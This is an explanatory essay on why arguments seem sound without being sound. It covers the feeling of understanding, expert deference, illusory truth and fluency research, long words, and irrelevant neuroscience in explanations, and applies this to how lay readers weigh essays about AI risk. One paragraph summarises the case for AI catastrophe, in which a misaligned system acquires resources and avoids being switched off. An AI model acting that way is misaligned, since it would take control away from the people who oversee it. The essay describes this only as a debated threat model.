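# Why Arguments Seem Sound: Fluency, Jargon and Illusions of Understanding, and How They Bear on Arguments about AI Risk

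## Why can an argument seem sound without being sound?

An argument can seem well supported to its readers and still give them little reason to accept its conclusion. Philosophers treat this as a problem about knowledge and trust, and ask how someone who does not know a field can tell good reasoning in it from bad. Psychologists study how people read arguments. In a typical experiment, they change one feature of a text, such as the difficulty of the wording or a mention of the brain, keep the reasoning the same, and measure whether readers' ratings change. Both lines of work bear on public disputes in which most people cannot check the reasoning, such as the dispute over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe.

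Consider an invented example. Someone asks why people forget names more often than faces, and gets this answer:

> People forget names more often than faces because names are harder to keep in memory.

Someone else answers:

> People forget names more often than faces because names, owing to their lower mnemonic retention profile, are harder to keep in memory.

Both the short answer and the long one are circular, because they restate the thing to be explained without adding a cause. "Mnemonic" means "to do with memory", and a "retention profile" can only be a matter of how well people retain something, so the long answer amounts to the claim that names are hard to remember because they are hard to remember. Any observation that supported the long answer would support the short one equally. A different answer would be that most names are arbitrary labels, and nothing in a person's looks or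 work hints at them. That may be false, but it proposes a cause, and a researcher could check it by testing whether people remember descriptive nicknames better than surnames.

### What "sound" means

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. This logicians' sense of "sound" is not quite the one meant here, because a circular argument can meet it. "Names are hard to remember, therefore names are hard to remember" is sound by this definition if names are hard to remember. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *An Epistemological Approach to Argumentation*, accordingly holds that circularity is not a formal defect, though it may be objectionable on other grounds. On one account, a good argument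 lets people reach a justified belief in the conclusion through a justified belief in the premises. A circular argument cannot do that for anyone who doubted the conclusion to begin with.

Most arguments of practical interest are inductive rather than deductive. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* describes the premises of an inductive argument as supplying some grounds for the conclusion without guaranteeing it. The strength of those grounds is called the argument's *evidential support*. The more the premises raise the probability of the conclusion, the more they support it.

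Validity and evidential support are properties of the argument and do not depend on who reads it. *Perceived soundness* is how well supported the argument seems to a reader. *Processing fluency* is how easy information feels to take in. *Explanatory satisfaction*, which most of the experiments measure, is a reader's rating of how good or satisfying an explanation is. One of these can be high while another is low. The long answer about names is less fluent than the short one, yet some readers may find it more satisfying because it sounds expert. Whether lay readers on balance react to jargon this way is an empirical question. A reader can also find an explanation satisfying without believing it.

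*Understanding* is different. Philosophers dispute the details, but one family of views in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) treats it as a grasp of how things depend on one another, along with the abilities that come with that grasp. Mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an engine they have never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. By that standard, someone who understands why we forget names should be able to predict which names we will forget less often. Neither circular answer gives a reader that ability, though either might leave a reader with the pleasant sense of having learned something.

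### The feeling of understanding

The philosopher J. D. Trout (2002) argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that the sense of understanding is a poor guide to actual understanding. People accept an explanation when it "feels right", but this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for the explanation to be good. Trout uses the history of science to show that it is not sufficient. Galen presumably had the feeling when he traced melancholy to black bile. Ptolemy thought it pointless to look for the causes of falling, since he believed he had already established that the earth sits at the centre of the universe and that heavy objects move towards it. Trout's argument that the feeling is not necessary rests partly on research on implicit learning, which found that people recognise words faster in voices they have heard before, without being aware that they learned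 anything about the voices.

Trout argues that the feeling of understanding is in good part a product of two biases. One is hindsight bias. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, and afterwards asked them to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher odds than they really had to the things they thought had happened, and lower odds to the things they thought had not. When they were asked three to six months later, 84 percent showed the bias. Explanation also works backwards from a known outcome, so a story that leads up to an outcome can make it look inevitable even if nobody foresaw it.

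The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people factual questions, such as which causes of death are most frequent, and asked for the odds that their answers were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, which should mean about one error in a hundred answers, they were right 73 percent of the time. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85 to 90 percent of the time. Trout suggests that people stop looking for alternatives when the settled feeling arrives, whether or not they have found the cause.

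Trout's argument has gaps. The overconfidence figures concern factual questions, and Trout applies them to explanations on the ground that there is no reason to expect a difference, which is weaker than evidence that there is none. The historical cases are a selection, and nobody has counted how often the same feeling accompanied theories that turned out to be true, though Trout grants that Darwin found natural selection satisfactory too. In the figures just given, people were badly overconfident, but they were right more often when they were surer. This suggests that a sense of understanding is some evidence that an explanation is true, but much weaker evidence than it feels.

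Trout's critics mostly accept his point about the feeling of understanding. In *Discussion note*, Henk de Regt (2004) took Trout to be dismissing understanding altogether, and defended a pragmatic account on which understanding matters to knowledge. Trout replied in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* that de Regt had misread him, since he had distinguished genuine understanding from counterfeit understanding. They disagree about what genuine understanding is, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de Regt agrees that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* reports that scientists are also prone to a false sense of understanding, and that laypeople commonly believe they can explain how a helicopter stays up until someone asks them to.

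### Judging the argument or judging the arguer

Laypeople often cannot check whether an argument is sound, even when they know that the feeling of soundness is unreliable. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explains why by imagining a novice who has to choose between two experts who contradict each other. Much of what the experts say consists of *esoteric* statements, which belong to the field and whose truth the novice cannot determine from his own knowledge. He may not know the vocabulary, or he may understand a statement and still have no way to tell whether it is true. The second problem is more likely to mislead readers of a well-written essay, because plain prose makes the claims easier to understand without making them easier to verify.

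A novice in this position can seldom get what Goldman calls *direct argumentative justification*, which would require him to be justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they support the conclusion. He may still get the *indirect* kind by watching how the experts argue. Suppose one expert rebuts all the evidence the other offers, but the other never rebuts his. The novice cannot assess the rebuttals, but he can reason that the best explanation is that the expert who offers them knows more, and that people who know more are more often right. The phrase "mnemonic retention profile" may persuade readers in a similar way. It adds no direct support, but people who command a field's vocabulary know the field more often than people who don't. The inference from vocabulary to knowledge is therefore reasonable, though weak, because a writer can learn the vocabulary without learning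 the field.

Goldman is wary of his own proposal. Quick, smooth replies might suggest mastery of the evidence, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Public debates over evolution in the 1970s and 1980s support his concern, since scientists sometimes lost to the creationist Duane Gish and others, as Bishop and Trout recount in *The Epistemic Virtues of a Closed Mind* (2021). An essay is worse than a debate in this respect because it has no opponent. The author chooses, words and answers the objections, so every rebuttal appears to succeed, whatever the merits of the case.

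Goldman lists four other things a novice can consult, none of which depends on how well anyone writes: the agreement of additional experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Each has problems. For instance, agreement means little when a guru's followers repeat what the guru believes.

### When every argument convinces

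The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described the same predicament from his own experience in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory of the ancient world, and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to those, and so on for several rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, whose theories were about as convincing as Velikovsky's but incompatible with one another. At least some of the arguments that had seemed to him practically proven therefore had to be false. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

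His reasoning has a simple mathematical form. By Bayes' rule, the odds a reader should give a thesis after finding an essay for it convincing are

odds after = odds before × P(convincing if true) / P(convincing if false).

Suppose a reader gives a surprising thesis a 10 percent chance of being true. If skilled essays convince him 90 percent of the time whether or not their theses are true, being convinced is no evidence for the thesis, and he should stay at 10 percent. If essays for true theses still convince him 90 percent of the time but essays for false ones convince him only 60 percent of the time, he should move to about 14 percent. For one persuasive essay to bring him to 50 percent, essays for false theses would have to convince him only 10 percent of the time.

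Alexander does not recommend this policy for every argument. He says he trusts his own reason in most cases, and gives up on it only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also sees a drawback. The claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird to people who grew up among believers in it, so a rule of ignoring arguments for weird claims would keep them believers. He thinks people who never learn the helplessness are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. One might add that the formula applies to an essay as a whole. A reader who can verify even one premise has a different sort of evidence, with its own fraction, so the advice is strongest where he can verify nothing.

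It also requires someone to defer to, as Alexander could defer to the archaeologists. Bishop and Trout, whose advice is close to his, recommend unwavering deference to *settled* science, meaning an expert consensus confirmed by several independent disciplines. They have in mind subjects like climate change, where one website lists 198 myths and no layperson could work through the replies to them all. Their rule gives a layperson nobody to defer to on questions that experts have not settled.

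Arguments about AI risk leave most readers in that position. The usual case for alarm is roughly this. Companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at most intellectual work. Their training methods do not let them set a system's goals precisely, or confirm afterwards what the goals are. A very capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. People might therefore lose control of it permanently, and might not survive. People who dismiss the risk deny one or more of these steps. Researchers can test some of the steps on existing systems, but nobody can test the catastrophe itself by experiment, and experts disagree about what the partial evidence shows. That evidence is in technical papers that few outsiders read. Essayists join the pieces into a case for or against, so lay readers tend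 to encounter both the warning and the dismissal in essays of a few thousand words by practised writers.

### Reading the experiments

A few research terms are needed to judge how much the features of prose matter. The *standardised effect size*, written *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of the scores:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation.

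Suppose that people who read the long answer about names rate it 4.4 out of 7 on average, people who read the short one rate it 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.6. Then *d* = 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, *d* = 0.25 means that a random reader of the long answer gives a higher rating than a random reader of the short one about 57 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. At *d* = 0.8 the figure is about 71 percent. Some researchers report *g*, which is *d* reduced slightly to correct for small samples, but neither number measures whether readers changed their minds.

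*Preregistration* means recording the hypothesis, sample size and analysis before seeing the data. Without it, researchers can try many analyses and publish whichever one gives a significant result. If they run twenty independent tests for effects that do not exist, at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, they have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one false positive.

*Replication* means running a study again with new participants. The repeat often yields a smaller effect than the original, partly because only large observed differences are statistically significant in small studies. With twenty people in each group, *d* must be about 0.64 or more to reach the customary threshold. If the true effect is 0.2, any study of that size that detects it must have overestimated it at least threefold, and journals have tended to prefer studies that detect an effect. A large preregistered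 replication therefore usually deserves more weight than the small study that made an effect famous.

Designs also differ in what each participant sees. In a *between-participants* design, each person reads one version of a text, and the researchers compare groups. In a *within-participants* design, each person reads several versions or several texts, so differences between generous and harsh raters cancel out and a smaller sample is enough. But comparing texts changes the task. Someone who has just struggled through a hard passage notices that the next one is easy, which can magnify an effect of fluency. Someone who sees both answers about names side by side may notice that the extra phrase is padding. Someone reading a single essay at home makes neither comparison, so the between-participants result is usually the better guide to how that person will react.

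## Does text that is easier to process seem truer?

People rate a statement as somewhat truer if they have seen or heard it before. In the 1977 experiment that established this *truth effect*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had people listen to forty statements and rate each from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). Some were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and others false, such as a claim that the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947. In a later session, the same people heard twenty of the old statements mixed with twenty new ones and rated the old ones higher. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe the experiment and give the usual explanation, that repetition makes a statement easier to process. If that is right, anything else that makes a statement easier to read should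 also make it seem truer, including the colour of the print and the choice of words. The short circular answer about forgetting names should then seem truer than the long one.

### From ease to belief

The explanation is that readers notice when a sentence is easy to take in but are poor at telling why, so they treat the ease as a sign that the sentence is true. The ease can come from having seen the sentence before, from rhyme, from a good fit with the sentences around it, or from sharp print.

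A simpler possible explanation of the 1977 result is that people remember hearing a statement and infer that it is probably true, since people mostly say true things. This does happen, but Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992) found a similar effect for statements that participants had been told were false. They told participants that every statement in a man's voice was true and every statement in a woman's voice was false, or the reverse. Participants later judged statements from the "false" voice true more often than new statements, although anyone who remembered the voice would have marked them false. Participants might still have remembered the statement and forgotten the voice, so the result does not isolate a feeling of ease.

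What people infer from ease also depends on what they have learned about it. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which Unkelbach (2007) trained people on easy questions of fact. For some participants the true statements always appeared in legible colours, and for others the false ones did. Everyone then judged obscure statements, and people who had seen legible falsehoods in training judged the legible statements true less often. In *When Fluency Signals Truth*, Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014) used feedback to teach some participants that judging by legibility gave correct answers and others that it did not. Participants relied on legibility more when it had worked. According to *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, repetition can raise ratings of fakeness as well as truth, which would be odd if ease simply made statements seem good.

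A rival account, the *referential theory*, holds that a statement seems true mainly because it matches what is in memory. The words of a statement refer to things a person already has some memory of, and reading the statement links those memories together. Someone who reads that Osorno is in Chile now has a link between Osorno and Chile, so the statement matches that link and seems true the next time they read it. The theory also implies that repeating "Osorno" and "Chile" in statements that contradict each other should not make the statements seem truer, because the links conflict. *Illusory implications* discusses an older proposal by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert that people believe any idea they entertain and have to unbelieve it afterwards.

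The two main accounts are compatible, since a well-linked memory would itself make a statement easier to process. But if a feeling of ease is enough, sharp lettering should make a claim seem truer, whereas if the effect depends on links in memory, there is no obvious reason why lettering should matter. The experiments on print are therefore important for testing whether ease alone is enough, even though their effects are small.

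### Repetition

Of the things that make text easier to process, repetition has by far the most evidence for making it seem truer. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated an average effect of *g* = 0.37 (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If truth ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a repeated statement would exceed a random rating of a new one about 60 percent of the time.

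The correction was needed because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, and few small studies reported finding nothing. In *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) catalogued 181 studies. Of the 129 with an overall test of the effect, 124 (96 percent) reported it. Even if the effect were real in every study, that success rate would require much larger samples than psychologists usually collect. Henderson and colleagues cite a success rate of 44 percent for psychology studies that journals agreed to publish before the results were known.

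Henderson and colleagues planned a meta-analysis but abandoned it because so many papers left out the figures needed to compute an effect size, and they thought it unsafe to fill the gaps with estimates. Ye and colleagues did use estimates. Of their 366 effect sizes, 136 needed an estimated standard deviation and 282 an estimated correlation. Varying those estimates from one extreme to the other only moved the average effect between 0.35 and 0.44, so it is unlikely that the estimates created an effect where there was none. Their correction for publication bias is less reliable, because the method becomes less accurate when results vary a lot between studies.

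These results vary enormously. Ye and colleagues' figures imply that the true effect differs between comparisons with a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is larger than the average effect. On a bell curve, that would put roughly one comparison in five at zero or below. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular situation, and the conditions matter more. Some of their averages by condition are these:

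| Condition | Average *g* | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| At first exposure, people only read or listened | 0.47 | 73 |
| At first exposure, people did some unrelated task | 0.42 | 213 |
| At first exposure, people judged whether the statement was true | 0.10 | 78 |
| Ordinary statements, mostly trivia | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 12 |
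| Something at first exposure indicated that the statement was false | −0.18 | 40 |
| More than a week between exposure and test | 0.25 | 41 |

These averages do not adjust for other differences between the studies, but the differences due to the first task and to signs of falsity remained after adjustment. The first encounter seems to matter most. People who ask themselves whether a statement is true when they first read it show little or no effect later, though this protection seems to wear off after about two days. General warnings that some statements may be false made no detectable difference, but specific signs of falsity reversed the effect on average. Sixteen effect sizes come from experiments that, like Begg's, attached a statement to an unreliable source. They average −0.73, so Begg's participants, who came to believe statements from the "false" voice, were not typical.

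Repetition raised belief in true and false statements by similar amounts (0.46 and 0.33, not a significant difference), so it did not help people tell them apart. Repeating a statement in different words also raised belief in it. The average effect of paraphrases was 0.63, which did not differ reliably from that of exact repetition, though it came from only sixteen effect sizes. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) found that additional repetitions raise belief by progressively smaller amounts.

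There may also be a limit to what repetition can make believable. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which it did not reliably raise belief in extremely implausible statements, such as "the earth is a perfect square". But Aktepe and Heck, psychologists at the University of Marburg, describe the evidence on highly implausible statements as conflicting. A rating scale will not show a small rise in belief if nearly everyone chooses "definitely false" whether or not they have seen the statement before.

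The biggest uncertainty in applying these results to someone reading a single essay comes from the study design. Of the 366 comparisons, 361 were within-participants and only five were between-participants. Those five averaged 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is compatible with no effect or with one larger than the overall average.

### Print and wording

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether being easier to read makes a statement seem truer even without repetition. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements each, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen in colours that were easier to read (blue and red) or harder to read (green, yellow and light blue). The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier-to-read ones true more often than that. The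 effect was small, at about *d* = 0.13, or a third of the corrected average effect of repetition.

Later researchers suggested that legibility makes a statement seem truer when it comes as a surprise, so a legible statement should seem truest after a run of illegible ones. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke reported such an effect in 2008. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce it in two online experiments, one of them preregistered. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, which suggests the contrast did make them easier to process. But neither the contrast nor an unexpected change in contrast affected how true the statements seemed. When Aktepe and Heck combined their data with the published studies, the effect of contrast looked less robust than researchers had thought.

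This is a problem for the fluency account, because the text became easier to process but people did not believe it more. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* reports a related problem. In one of its two experiments, participants learned from coloured print to treat ease as a sign of falsehood, but did not apply this to repeated statements. Unkelbach had found that people did. These results are easier to explain if repetition also does something that easy-to-read print does not, such as strengthening links in memory. The fluency account could still be right, since sharp colours may produce less ease than repetition does, or people may read faster without feeling any difference.

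Hansen and Wänke (2010) reported that concrete sentences seem truer than abstract ones. For example, people were more inclined to believe that Dickens "wrote" *Miss Sara Sampson*, a play by Lessing, than that it "is by" Dickens. In an experiment with 46 participants, the effect was *dz* = 0.48 (the average difference between each person's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences). By August 2018 the paper had been cited 102 times, including in work on political persuasion and eyewitness testimony.

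Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019) repeated the experiment with about five times as many people in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*. The original study's first author checked the translated statements beforehand. In person, 246 students gave the concrete sentences an average truth rating of 3.57 out of 6 and the abstract ones 3.54. Online, 220 people gave them 3.66 and 3.63. The effect sizes were 0.08 and 0.11, and neither differed significantly from zero. These results are compatible with a very small effect but not with one near the original estimate.

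McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people judged aphorisms more accurate when they rhymed. Reber and Unkelbach give the example of "Birds of a feather flock together" against "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". This pair illustrates the manipulation well but would be a poor test, because most English speakers have heard the rhyming version many times and "conjointly" is an odd word. A test that separates the effect of rhyme from that of familiarity needs unfamiliar rhymes and equally natural alternatives.

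### Long words

Most of this research uses single sentences, but the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer used whole passages to test whether long words make a writer seem clever. When he polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4 percent admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports five experiments on whether this works.

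In the first, he took extracts from graduate school application essays and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. In a milder version, he replaced only every third eligible word. Seventy-one students each read one extract and decided whether to admit the applicant. On a scale from −7 for a confident rejection to 7 for a confident acceptance, the originals averaged 0.67, the milder versions −0.17 and the full versions −2.1.

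The altered essays may have been worse because the thesaurus supplied the wrong words, so Oppenheimer tested the effect in two other ways. He found two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes, one more complex than the other. Students rated the author of the simpler one as more intelligent, whether or not they knew it was Descartes. He also used a thesaurus to replace the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with short ones. Students rated the author of the simplified version 4.80 out of 7 for intelligence, against 4.26 for the original, although careless substitution should have made this version worse too.

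The last two experiments changed only the look of the text. An essay in a hard-to-read italic font got its author a rating of 4.04, against 4.50 in Times New Roman. But when Oppenheimer printed an essay on a machine that was running out of toner, the author's rating went *up*, from 4.0 to 5.0. He argues that everyone recognises a page that is low on toner. Readers could see that the difficulty had nothing to do with the writer, made an allowance for it, and made too large a one. If so, ease matters only while its source goes unnoticed, which is what the third step of the fluency account requires. (Others have proposed hard-to-read fonts as an aid to careful thinking, which is a separate claim.)

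Oppenheimer's results are too weak to support his claim that the harm done by needless complexity is "extremely robust". In two-sided tests, the application, Descartes and font experiments have *p*-values of about 0.09, 0.06 and 0.10, all above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the dissertation experiment falls almost exactly on it. The toner experiment is significant, but with only 27 participants, it could have reached significance only if the observed difference was about *d* = 0.8 or more. Four results in the same direction would still be good evidence together if Oppenheimer ran no other experiments that failed, but outsiders can't check this because the experiments weren't preregistered.

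The students in Oppenheimer's experiments were also judging the author, not the truth of what the author wrote. The result is relevant to Goldman's novice, who has to decide which expert to trust, but it is not an example of the truth effect. And the students may have misjudged the author. Oppenheimer cites a study by Pennebaker and King in which students who used more long words had higher exam grades and admission test scores. Long words that come naturally to a writer may be a sign of ability, even if words from a thesaurus are not.

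### When ease is a reasonable cue

Whether readers are wrong to rely on ease depends on how often true and false claims read easily. Reber and Unkelbach put the question in terms of Bayes' rule, written here with probabilities instead of odds:

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)].

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that 60 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones read easily. If the claim reads easily, the reader's belief should rise to (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 60 percent. Now suppose that skilled writers get to work on both kinds of claim:

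| True claims that read easily | False claims that read easily | Belief after an easy read, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 85% | 51% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 43% |

If true and false claims are equally polished, ease of reading doesn't help a reader tell them apart, just as persuasiveness doesn't help with Alexander's equally convincing essays. If writers put more work into the false claims, ease should make a reader more suspicious. So a habit of trusting text that is easy to read can be sensible in ordinary life but useless in a genre where everybody writes well.

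Reber and Unkelbach instead defend ease as a guide to truth by considering only statements that a person has met before. They assume that repetition makes the true and false ones equally easy to process. The formula then reduces to P(true | easy) = P(true), so if most of the statements people meet are true, an easy statement is more likely true than false. They adopt Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, and they count a process as reliable if it is right more than half the time. In their example, 90 percent of familiar statements are true and people accept 60 percent of both the true and the false ones, so people are right in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58 percent of cases.

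The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't depend on ease. The 90 percent is the share of true statements among those people meet, so someone who accepted every one of them would be right 90 percent of the time. Ease could still help to separate the statements people make from the vast number they never make. One of the paper's reviewers worked out an example. Suppose that one in a thousand of all possible statements is true, and that a third of the true ones but only one in a thousand of the false ones are easy to process. An easy statement then has a 25 percent chance of being true, which is 250 times the chance for possible statements in general. Ease is strong evidence of truth in this example, but an easy statement is still more likely false than true and falls short of Reber and Unkelbach's threshold.

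Reber and Unkelbach also give reasons to think that true statements are easier to process. The Great Pyramid has one height, but countless wrong figures are possible, so the right figure should come up more often than any particular wrong one, unless one error spreads widely. True statements also agree with one another, and experiments have found that coherent groups of words are easier to process than incoherent ones. Reber and Unkelbach acknowledge that there was little direct evidence on how often true and false statements feel easy to process in everyday life.

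*Truth feels easy* reports five experiments with 712 participants in all. People judged true statements easier to read than false ones, and correct sums easier than incorrect ones. But a large preregistered replication found the difference between true and false statements only when people knew whether the statement was true. So ease seems to follow from what a person already believes, and it doesn't help a reader judge unfamiliar claims, where a cue would be useful.

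Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024) argue in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* that it is rational to believe repeated statements more when their source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes. Their model explains the effect of repetition without relying on a feeling of ease. Suppose a newspaper is three times as likely to print any given true statement as any given false one. Reading a statement there once triples the odds that it is true, and reading it again in an independent report triples them again. If the newspaper mostly printed falsehoods, repetition should lower belief.

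To test this, Orchinik and colleagues showed 16 news headlines to each of 4,947 participants in a preregistered experiment (*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*). Twelve of the headlines were true in one condition and four in the other. The six headlines repeated in the test were half true and half false in both conditions, so only the quality of the surrounding material differed. Repetition raised belief much less when most of the headlines were false. Most people in that condition showed no truth effect, and some believed headlines less after repetition. The average effects of repetition were all small, ranging from 0.8 to 3.8 points on a 100-point scale.

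These results fit the earlier finding that people learn what ease means. The model may therefore explain why the habit is useful, while the fluency account or the referential theory may explain how it works. But the habit is justified only if each repetition is a fresh report. An author who restates a claim five times in an essay may have checked it once or not at all, and ten essayists who take a claim from the same article add no evidence for it. Paraphrases also seem to produce the effect, so readers can be misled even when the claim is worded differently each time.

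### From sentences to arguments

These experiments differ greatly from reading an essay. Three quarters of the studies that Henderson, Westwood and Simons catalogued used trivia statements, 82 percent repeated the statements word for word, and most tested people in the same session. Researchers choose trivia because participants are unlikely to know the answers, which makes a small influence easier to detect. Someone weighing an argument usually has other things to consider, such as prior opinions, the author's reputation and the reasons given. Any of these might outweigh the effect of ease or give ease more ways to affect the judgment.

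Repetition might make an argument's premises seem truer. This would matter most for premises on which the reader has no view, since the experiments mostly use statements of that kind. But ratings of isolated sentences cannot show whether ease of processing also makes the step from premises to conclusion seem stronger. Oppenheimer's passages were long enough to contain an argument, but he asked readers only about the passages' authors. A direct test would give separate groups of readers the same argument in smooth or awkward prose, with a gap in the reasoning in half of the copies, and count how many readers in each group noticed the gap.

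## Do irrelevant brain facts make weak explanations seem better?

The psychologist Deena Weisberg and her colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2008. They varied the quality of the reasoning, but added irrelevant facts about the brain instead of changing how smoothly the prose read. The *seductive allure effect*, named after their paper *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, is people's tendency to rate an explanation of behaviour more highly if it mentions the brain, even if the mention explains nothing.

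### The 2008 experiment

Participants read about 18 established findings in psychology. After each one they read an explanation and rated how satisfying they found it on a seven-point scale. Some explanations were good, and were mostly the ones that researchers themselves give. Others were circular. Both kinds came with and without neuroscience. One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. In paraphrase, the four explanations were these:

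| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The curse happens because people find it hard to take someone else's point of view, and wrongly credit others with their own knowledge. | Scans suggest that the curse happens because of circuits in the frontal lobe that deal with self-knowledge. People find it hard to take someone else's point of view, and wrongly credit others with their own knowledge. |
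| Circular | The curse happens because people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. | Scans suggest that the curse happens because of circuits in the frontal lobe that deal with self-knowledge. People make more mistakes when they judge what others know. |

The brain sentence does not help explain the curse. Any judgement about what other people know must happen somewhere in the brain, and naming the place does not show why the judgements are too high.

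Weisberg and her colleagues tested neuroscience experts, students taking a neuroscience course, and 81 novices. All three groups could tell good explanations from circular ones when neither included neuroscience. Novices found the circular explanations more satisfying when they included neuroscience, but rated the good ones about the same either way. The brain facts appealed to the neuroscience students even more than to the novices. The experts recognised the facts as irrelevant and thought they made the good explanations worse.

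Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated the lay readers' part of the experiment five times with online participants. In all five, the group that read circular explanations with neuroscience rated them higher than the group that read them without it, and four of the differences were significant. Combined with the original result, the average rise was 0.40 points on the seven-point scale (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.57), or roughly *d* = 0.4. These readers were lenient even without the neuroscience, rating the circular explanations slightly above the midpoint of the scale on average. Väth and colleagues (2024) later used the same design in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*.

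### Length, wording and information

In *Critiquing a Classic*, the pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic pointed out that the versions with neuroscience were also longer and more complex than the others, and suggested a control that added extra psychology instead of neuroscience.

Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, noticed a subtler problem. In the plain circular explanation, the restatement comes right after "because", so it is easy to see that no reason has been given. In the neuroscience version, the brain fact comes after "because" and the restatement follows in a separate sentence, which might by itself have led readers to miss the circularity. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues therefore left the explanation intact and added the brain fact in its own sentence at the end. Students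 still gave higher ratings to explanations with the brain fact, and this time it helped the good explanations as well as the circular ones. In a further experiment, superfluous neuroscience raised ratings more than superfluous social science did, which suggests that the added length did not fully explain the effect.

That comparison has a weakness, because a stray fact from social science may look out of place and drag ratings down. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, dealt with this by trimming the neuroscience versions to the length of the plain ones. They also padded the plain ones with empty talk about psychology until they matched the original neuroscience versions. Each participant read only long or only short explanations, either all with neuroscience or all without. These are the average ratings on a scale from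 −3 to 3, with effect sizes worked out from the published standard deviations:

| Comparison | Average ratings | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| With neuroscience or without | 0.34 and 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Long or short | 0.34 and 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Good or circular | 0.58 and −0.13 | 0.41 |

The critics were right that length matters, and empty psychological padding raised ratings about as much as brain facts did. But brain facts also had an effect of their own. They did not clearly help circular explanations more than good ones, and on one of the four findings they slightly lowered the ratings, though not significantly. The quality of the explanation mattered about three times as much as either the padding or the brain facts.

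A small rise in ratings could still hide the difference between a good explanation and a bad one. To test this, Weisberg and colleagues showed people a good explanation and a circular one for the same finding and asked which was more satisfying, with "both are equal" as a third option. People chose the good one on 63.5 percent of trials when neither explanation contained neuroscience and on 72 percent when both did. When only the circular one contained it, they chose the good one on 51.7 percent. Most of this drop came from undergraduates. Among online workers, adding neuroscience to only the circular explanation made no significant difference compared with adding it to neither. One participant thought an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Another saw the flaw and complained that mentioning the frontal lobe "just states where the processing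 is occurring".

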